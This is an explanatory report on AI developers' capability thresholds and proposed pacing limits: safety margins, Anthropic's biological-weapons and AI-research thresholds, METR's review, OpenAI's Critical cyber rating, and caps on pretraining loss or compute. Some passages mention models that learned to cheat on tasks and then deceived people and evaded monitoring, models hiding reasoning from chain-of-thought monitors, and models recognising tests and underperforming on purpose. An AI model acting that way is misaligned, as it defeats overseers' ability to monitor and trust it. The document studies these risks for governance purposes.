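| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon | High: meaningful help for novices making known weapons. Critical: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or producing one without human help | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale; a lower level covers significant harm |
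| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past; at a higher level, automating any team that improves AI at similar cost |

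The companies attach different responses to these levels. OpenAI's version 2 requires safeguards to be ready before a High model is released, and also requires them during development for a Critical model. Google requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before release, and recommends stronger protection against theft at higher levels. Anthropic lists the steps it plans to take by itself separately from those the whole industry ought to take, and says it "cannot commit" to taking the industry-wide steps if other companies don't.

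That separation was the largest loosening in Anthropic's policy. Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in the new version but tightened other parts by requiring a risk report every three to six months and outside review in some cases. A revision in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request such a review.

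In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google's recent changes mostly made its framework stricter. The 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and the 2026 version added what Google DeepMind (2025) calls tracked capability levels, which trigger a proportionate response at a lower level of ability. The framework still lets Google accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

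### How far below the threshold should a test give warning?

Anthropic's 2023 policy included an explicit safety margin, measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as additional training compute. The company planned to design its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and it would test the model after each fourfold increase. If a model passed the alarm level just after one test, the next test would catch it with a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) remaining before the dangerous level. Training could continue within that remaining margin while staff analysed the results.

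The time this leaves depends on the pace of progress. The current policy gives an example in which training compute triples and training methods improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it grows 81-fold in a year.

| Part of the margin | Time at ninefold growth a year | Time at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| From one test to the next (factor of 4) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
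| From the alarm level to the threshold (factor of 6) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Least time left after a test gives warning (factor of 1.5) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

A margin that looks fixed in compute therefore halves in time when progress doubles. It also has to absorb all errors in the tests.

The scheme proved hard to follow. In its first year, Anthropic ran one set of tests three days late, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. In October 2024 it removed that figure from the policy, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how much margin a model needed. It kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months instead of three for improvements made after training. Anthropic argued that the three-month interval had forced its staff to test often when they could have been designing better tests. That is a reasonable defence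 of the longer interval, but the argument for dropping the sixfold figure is weaker, because uncertainty about a margin is normally a reason to make it larger.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers name dangerous abilities, or "tripwires", in advance and commit to safeguards for each. One example is the ability to advise a person with fairly common expertise on making a weapon of mass destruction. A tripwire is closer to a limit than an alarm level, because a model that has reached it is already dangerous without safeguards. The warning has to come from easier tests, using simpler tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could complete. A model that fails these tasks does not yet need further testing.

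Google runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds set to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or change the thresholds to preserve what it calls its safety buffer. It may also move a threshold if a model sets off an alert while still far from the critical level. Moving a threshold is sensible if it was set wrongly at first, but Google doesn't publish the buffer's size, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the alert.

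The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, requires a safety margin. Developers must define measurable levels based on abilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for improvements after the tests, for tests that understate a model's abilities, and for safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Nuclear engineers can calculate a margin by adding up known instrument errors, but AI developers have no comparable record of how wrong their tests have been.

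### Claude Opus 4: acting because the danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was safely below the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed Anthropic to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

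In the most informative trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and those who also had the model scored 63%, an improvement by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was just under the lower threshold, but the groups were small and the true factor could easily have been higher.

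Anthropic made the decision itself and released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters that check questions and answers for help with such weapons, and security measures such as limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The filters were narrow enough that most users would never notice them, so a false alarm would do little harm. Under the cost formula, the company was therefore right to act without proof.

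Anthropic said it might relax these safeguards if further work showed that the model didn't need them. Instead, it now acts as though its models have crossed a threshold for helping people obtain such weapons, according to a news report carried by Webull. The threshold triggered the safeguards in time, but it could not reveal that part of the protection was missing. In August 2026, the company disclosed that its filters for chemical and biological weapons had had a gap that it failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

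### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such AI could bring every other dangerous ability closer. One way to reach the threshold is for the pace of progress to double. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall abilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much, and twice as fast as it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

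The definition changed twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach than one based only on how much AI helps.

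In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the organisation's assessment, explains how much more research work it would take to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means raising yearly growth from ninefold to 81-fold. If training compute still grows threefold, better methods must supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of improvement at their usual pace (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computer time for experiments. If the two matter equally and computer time does not increase, tripling the pace at which methods improve takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much at first, and perhaps ten once the easiest improvements are gone. An alarm based on the pace of progress will therefore go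 off long after one based on researchers' productivity.

#### What METR found

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's progress. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

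The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the factor was 1.4. Either the data had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' were.

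METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work might be slower.

These results cannot settle whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2, because the estimate is close to that threshold and highly uncertain in both directions. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated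 from the same report that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

#### The declaration and what followed

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing to US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single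 model.

Anthropic was right to rely on expectations, because test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it. In an earlier filing, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had recognised a past acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observation, and Anthropic did not publish which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

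The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company's policy calls for ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, the use of AI to search those records for threats, and closer study of its models' behaviour. It also requires outside review of a risk report on such models if the public version omits important information. It requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors or when all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic does not. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

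Some of these measures take years to build. According to the policy, earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. A threshold based on researchers' productivity could have been one of these, and would have left more time to prepare.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI moved faster from alarm to response. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unfinished model it had tested internally for a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the test results and expert assessments, and says the company had reached its conclusion the night before.

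OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed the rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, without human direction at each stage. The company had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of the model's tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Before the release, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would be the first to use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, followed by organisations working on defence.

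A Critical rating describes what the model could do without safeguards, so the framework allows releasing the model if the safeguards work. The company's judgement of its safeguards therefore matters as much as the rating. OpenAI made both judgements, and it released the model less than four weeks after its first public warning.

### Vague levels and saturated tests

Many of the thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "severe", so two careful teams could disagree about whether the same model had crossed one. Anthropic argues that exact tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests change too often to write into a policy. It also found that fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. These points justify changing the tests, but a developer can still publish a numerical level for whatever test it uses.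 The factors of 2.8 and 5 for Claude Opus 4 let readers see how close the result was and argue about where the line should be.

A test saturates when models score so well that it can no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Early-warning tests all saturate eventually, because their tasks are easier than the dangerous ability they warn about. The developer must then find harder tests or treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic treated its biological-weapons threshold as crossed. For AI research, it relied increasingly on judgement. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its previous AI-research threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, which its policy would have required only after a model crossed the threshold.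 By August, its best task-based tests for AI research had saturated.

Judgement can be a poor substitute for measurement. Anthropic based its February conclusion that the risk was low partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and the way its questions were worded. METR agreed that the risk was low but did not think Anthropic's report had shown it.

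### Who should set and check the thresholds?

Developers can change a threshold that becomes inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it hasn't. He would prefer that companies keep their commitments even when a crossing seems unimportant.

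The record partly supports both predictions. In 2024, Anthropic decided that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help did not justify stricter safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that triggered only more tests and preparation. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from a stolen model. But it also applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model required it, and declared its AI-research threshold met when it could have waited for clearer data.

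Anthropic defends its looser commitments mainly by arguing that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and careful companies would lose influence and the ability to study advanced models. Google also says that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. This argument has force, but if every company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Anthropic concludes that third parties should govern all the leading developers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

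Outside checks are still limited. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though they must share the assessment with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's policy, welcomes the new lower thresholds but finds the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgement.

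METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That safety concern is legitimate, but the secrecy also protects a commercial advantage. METR kept the right to say when a conclusion depended on missing evidence, so readers can tell which conclusions they cannot check. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could examine such evidence without publishing it, as nuclear and bank supervisors routinely do.

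## Proposed limits on AI development: prediction loss, compute use and research speed

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards to a model. In late 2026, leaders of the main AI companies proposed going further and stopping work on more capable models until safety methods caught up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to slow down together, but a joint slowdown needs a variable that every company can measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training.

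### How to calculate loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is high when it gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

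loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and here it is about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that always predicted the correct next token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower loss is better, so a developer crosses a limit on loss by going below it.

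### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI measures loss on part of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, lists the figures and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
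| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would be as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki says he does not know which new abilities would come with it and that developers may not be testing for them.

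He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The proposal has a variable and a response but no level yet. Under most threshold rules, the response ends when the measured variable improves; for example, restrictions on restaurants end when hospital admissions fall. This limit would instead end when the ability to monitor AI improves. Similarly, a reactor operator who has passed a safety limit must wait for the regulator's permission to restart. But Pachocki does not say who would decide that developers had reached the monitoring milestone.

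### The case for using loss

Pachocki mainly argues that better prediction drives most new abilities. Ordinary tests go out of date once models get nearly every question right, while OpenAI has used the same measure of loss for years. Loss also falls when training methods improve, which a limit on training compute would miss.

Another advantage of loss is that a developer can measure it during pretraining and use it to help forecast how strong the pretrained model will be. The developer could therefore stop a training run at an agreed loss, before there is a finished model to test for dangerous abilities.

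Loss may also be related to how well people can monitor a model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. The written reasoning of such a model shows less of what it is doing. If this pattern holds, a cap on loss would keep today's monitoring useful while researchers look for a replacement. The cap would not be enough by itself, because changes in a model's design can also make it better at reasoning silently.

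The level needs to be chosen soon because loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one. An alarm set 0.02 above the limit would have given 11 months of warning at the old pace, but gives less than seven weeks at the new one.

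The fit uses only about a dozen models, and part of the change may come from how OpenAI measured them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the whole pattern.

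### Four weaknesses that Pachocki names

Pachocki lists four problems with his own measure. Companies measure loss on different data, so nobody can compare their figures directly. A regulator also cannot tell from a loss figure what a model can do. The measure is useful only if lower loss continues to bring new abilities, and even then nobody has been able to predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

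The third problem is that loss does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss.

Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about an eighth. A small drop in loss may matter more as a model gets closer to the lowest possible loss, so equal steps in a series of limits could allow larger and larger gains in ability.

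### Altman and Brockman's essay

On 30 November, two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, gave the company's support to the idea in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes the essay's two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. The second would require developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each capability threshold. The essay mentions perplexity as a way to measure progress.

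These principles do not specify the threshold level, the test for sufficient safeguards or who would apply that test. They also create a measurement problem, because loss does not measure a model's performance relative to people's. Someone would have to work out how large an advantage over humans a given loss corresponds to, and the answer would depend on the task.

Altman added in a statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a company demonstrates safety could hold for years. But such a limit would restrain the company only if someone else could reject the demonstration.

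### Kaplan's reply: equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can game it, and a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning.

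His evidence for the first drawback compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. A Chinese commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses differ by no more than 0.002. Much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Similarly, the score rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while loss barely changed.

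A limit of 0.90 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o1 and o3. Mowshowitz similarly argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training, because the two models differed little in loss. Since then, models with lower loss have again been more capable. The record suggests that a sharp fall in loss is a good reason to expect new abilities, but that a steady loss is no evidence of safety.

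Kaplan argues that if a cap on loss kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. A model trained this way may learn to get the reward without doing what its developer intended. The Chinese commentary cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and evaded monitoring in other situations. A cap on loss might therefore slow progress overall but make the remaining progress more dangerous.

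This is a serious objection to a cap on loss alone, but it does not show that unrestricted pretraining is safer. Developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, and better pretraining may make the resulting models harder to monitor. The objection supports adding a second variable that covers later training. Kaplan himself wants a limit to be based on several things, including a model's overall ability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

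### Why developers' figures are not comparable

A company's loss figure depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one company's tokens contain 4 bytes on average and the other's contain 3. (A byte is roughly one letter of English text.) The longer tokens are harder to guess because each contains more text:

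| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.70 per token would stop Company B but not Company A, although their models compress text equally well. Company B could also avoid the limit by switching to a tokenizer with 4-byte tokens, which would raise its reported loss to 0.80 without making the model any worse.

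This problem affects the companies now discussing a limit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to an uncorrected limit. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the correction was easy, and dividing by bytes rather than tokens does solve this part of the problem.

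Differences between private test sets are harder to correct for. One company's code may contain many repeated passages while another's is dense and unusual. Suppose the same model has a loss of 0.18 per byte on the first and 0.22 on the second, or 0.72 and 0.88 per 4-byte token. This difference of 0.16 is larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4 to its model at 0.76.

A shared test set would remove this difference if an outside body kept it secret and ran every company's pretrained model on it. The body would have to update the set as programming languages and styles changed, and check after each update that the old level still meant the same thing.

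### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the loss of the pretrained model and corrected it for the tokenizer. He then fitted an equation of the form

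capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The capability score came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index similar to Anthropic's. The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed loss grew 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so a gain that normally takes one year would take nearly two. At the ends of the interval, it would take about 1.3 or 2.9 years.

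The estimate does not depend much on the test data. Ivanov repeated the calculation with web pages, code and miscellaneous text and got nearly the same result. This partly answers critics who think OpenAI's loss has fallen mainly because its newer models train on more code.

The larger doubt is whether the past behaviour of open models predicts what leading companies would do under a cap. Those companies would move staff and chips from pretraining to later stages of training, so capability at fixed loss might grow faster than it did in the sample. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how large such gains can be. But a fixed pretrained model may eventually limit what reinforcement learning can add, and 18 months of data is too little to show where that limit would be.

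### Gaming a limit on loss

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

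A limit on prediction loss would give companies a reason to make their models score badly on the test, when normally they want to score well. In an extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, although it may be extremely capable.

A company could do the same thing more subtly. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. The average loss then rises by 0.08, which would make a model at 0.68 look like one at 0.76. An auditor would notice this at once from the loss for every token, but not from the average alone.

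Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch such obvious tricks and worry more about changes with an innocent explanation. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or include data that makes its predictions worse on the test set. Auditors would need to read the training code, inspect the data and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. The researchers still think loss is harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, because it is a definite variable.

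### Stored-up progress

Companies could still discover how to train models that a limit on prediction loss prohibits. These unused discoveries would accumulate, and a company could apply them all at once when the limit was loosened or when the company decided to break the agreement. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang.

Ivanov's rates give a rough idea of its size. Suppose a cap lasts two years and research on better methods continues at its usual pace. The leading models would gain 13.8 points on the index, compared with 26.6 without the cap. The difference of 12.8 points is about a year of normal progress, and one or two large training runs after the cap ended might recover most of it.

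Suppose also that a grave danger begins 20 points above today's level. Without the cap, models would reach it after 18 months. The cap would delay this by at least six months, until soon after the two years ended, but models would then pass the danger point in a sudden jump, with little time for tests to give warning. A thief who stole the unused methods could make the jump earlier.

Larsen and colleagues favour the cap despite this. The extra time is valuable unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay. Some of the stored-up progress may never cause a jump, because companies could keep the limit or raise it gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

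They answer the other objections in a similar way. They expect companies to amend the standard when someone games it, and think a limit that misses later training could still serve as a basis for broader ones. They are not worried about the exact level because they believe development should slow down now. That answer will not satisfy someone who wants a limit only near a particular danger. Later training also remains a problem. The researchers think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then help build more capable AI without breaking the cap.

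### What would lift the limit?

If a pause is to end at a milestone, people must be able to tell when they have reached it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. Pachocki's example has this difficulty because a new monitoring system could catch every deception that developers planted in a test, but the model might behave differently when it was not being tested. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests.

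Other variables raise the same two questions of who would verify the figure and what would end the restriction:

| Variable | Who could verify it | What could lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | An outside body with a secret test set and access to pretrained models | A stated advance in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | An auditor with records of all the company's chips | A more durable system of regulation |
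| Capability index | Independent testers with access to unreleased models | Proof of safeguards suited to the next level |
| Share of research done by AI | Evaluators working inside the company | Proof that people can oversee and stop the AI |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are possible conditions, not terms that companies have agreed.

### Capping the compute spent on capabilities research

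Four days before Pachocki's post, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to cap the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research. This covers any work that makes AI more capable, including training, experiments with new methods, preparing data and running AI models that help with these tasks. The company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or study safety.

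The company would first log every job on its chips and the number of chip-hours each job used. Chips differ in speed, so it would convert these hours into a common unit. AI programs and human reviewers would then classify each job, and an independent auditor would check the results before publication. In one example, the company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research.

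Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly. They do not expect the delay to be enough by itself, and want governments to use it to establish stronger rules, such as an international agreement.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research loses its effect as a company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces that compute by a factor of 4.3, but if the company's total compute tripled every year, the amount would return to its original level in about 16 months. A company could also switch its chips back to capabilities research as soon as the cap ended. The proposal's main advantage is that it slows the search for better methods as well as the training of new models, so the company would have made fewer discoveries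 by then than under a cap on loss.

The main difficulty is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research. An experiment on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any job with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps with safety, but they admit that many cases are unclear. A company would have a strong incentive to describe its work as safety research. The auditor would therefore need to understand the experiments, as well as count the chips and check that none were missing from the company's records.

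Those records would also help enforce other limits. A company that agreed to a limit on prediction loss could still train a forbidden model on undeclared chips, and an audit of all its computing would make this harder.

### Capability indices

A capability index measures a model after all its training, so it covers the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method behind it, called item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form,

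chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is 2 units higher and a is 1. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all available results, then converts the abilities into index points.

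This method lets researchers compare models that have taken different tests, as long as enough other models link the tests. It also reduces saturation, because researchers can add harder tests and keep the same scale.

An index has the opposite timing problem to loss when used to trigger a limit. Nobody can calculate a model's score until the model exists, so a developer might discover only after training that it had built something forbidden. An alarm level well below the limit would help, but the margin would be hard to choose because a point may reflect a larger change in capability at one part of the scale than at another. A ten-point rise might mean that a model has become able to design weapons, or only that it has become more reliable at work it could already do.

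The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could give its model poor tools or too little time to reason. Independent testers can repeat the tests on released models, but to test internal models they need the company's permission and its best software. They would also have to consider whether the model had recognised the test and deliberately done badly.

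### The share of research done by AI

Kaplan says the purpose of a limit is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. The most direct variable for that purpose is the share of AI research that AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures: this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

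That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which would be a weak basis for a binding limit. The figure also depends on how a company measures AI's share of the work. If AI did 90 short tasks and people did 10 long ones, AI's share would be 90% by number of tasks but might be less than half when measured by the hours the tasks would take a person. A company could also lower the share by having an employee approve each step, without making the research slower or safer.

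Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators could check these figures against records and interviews. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this work, but also that the public may not see most of the important evidence.

Anthropic's measure of oversight could determine when the limit is lifted. For example, companies could agree that AI may lead half of their research only after evaluators show that people can detect and stop harmful actions by AI agents. This would tie the limit closely to the danger, since more automation is tolerable if people can still intervene.

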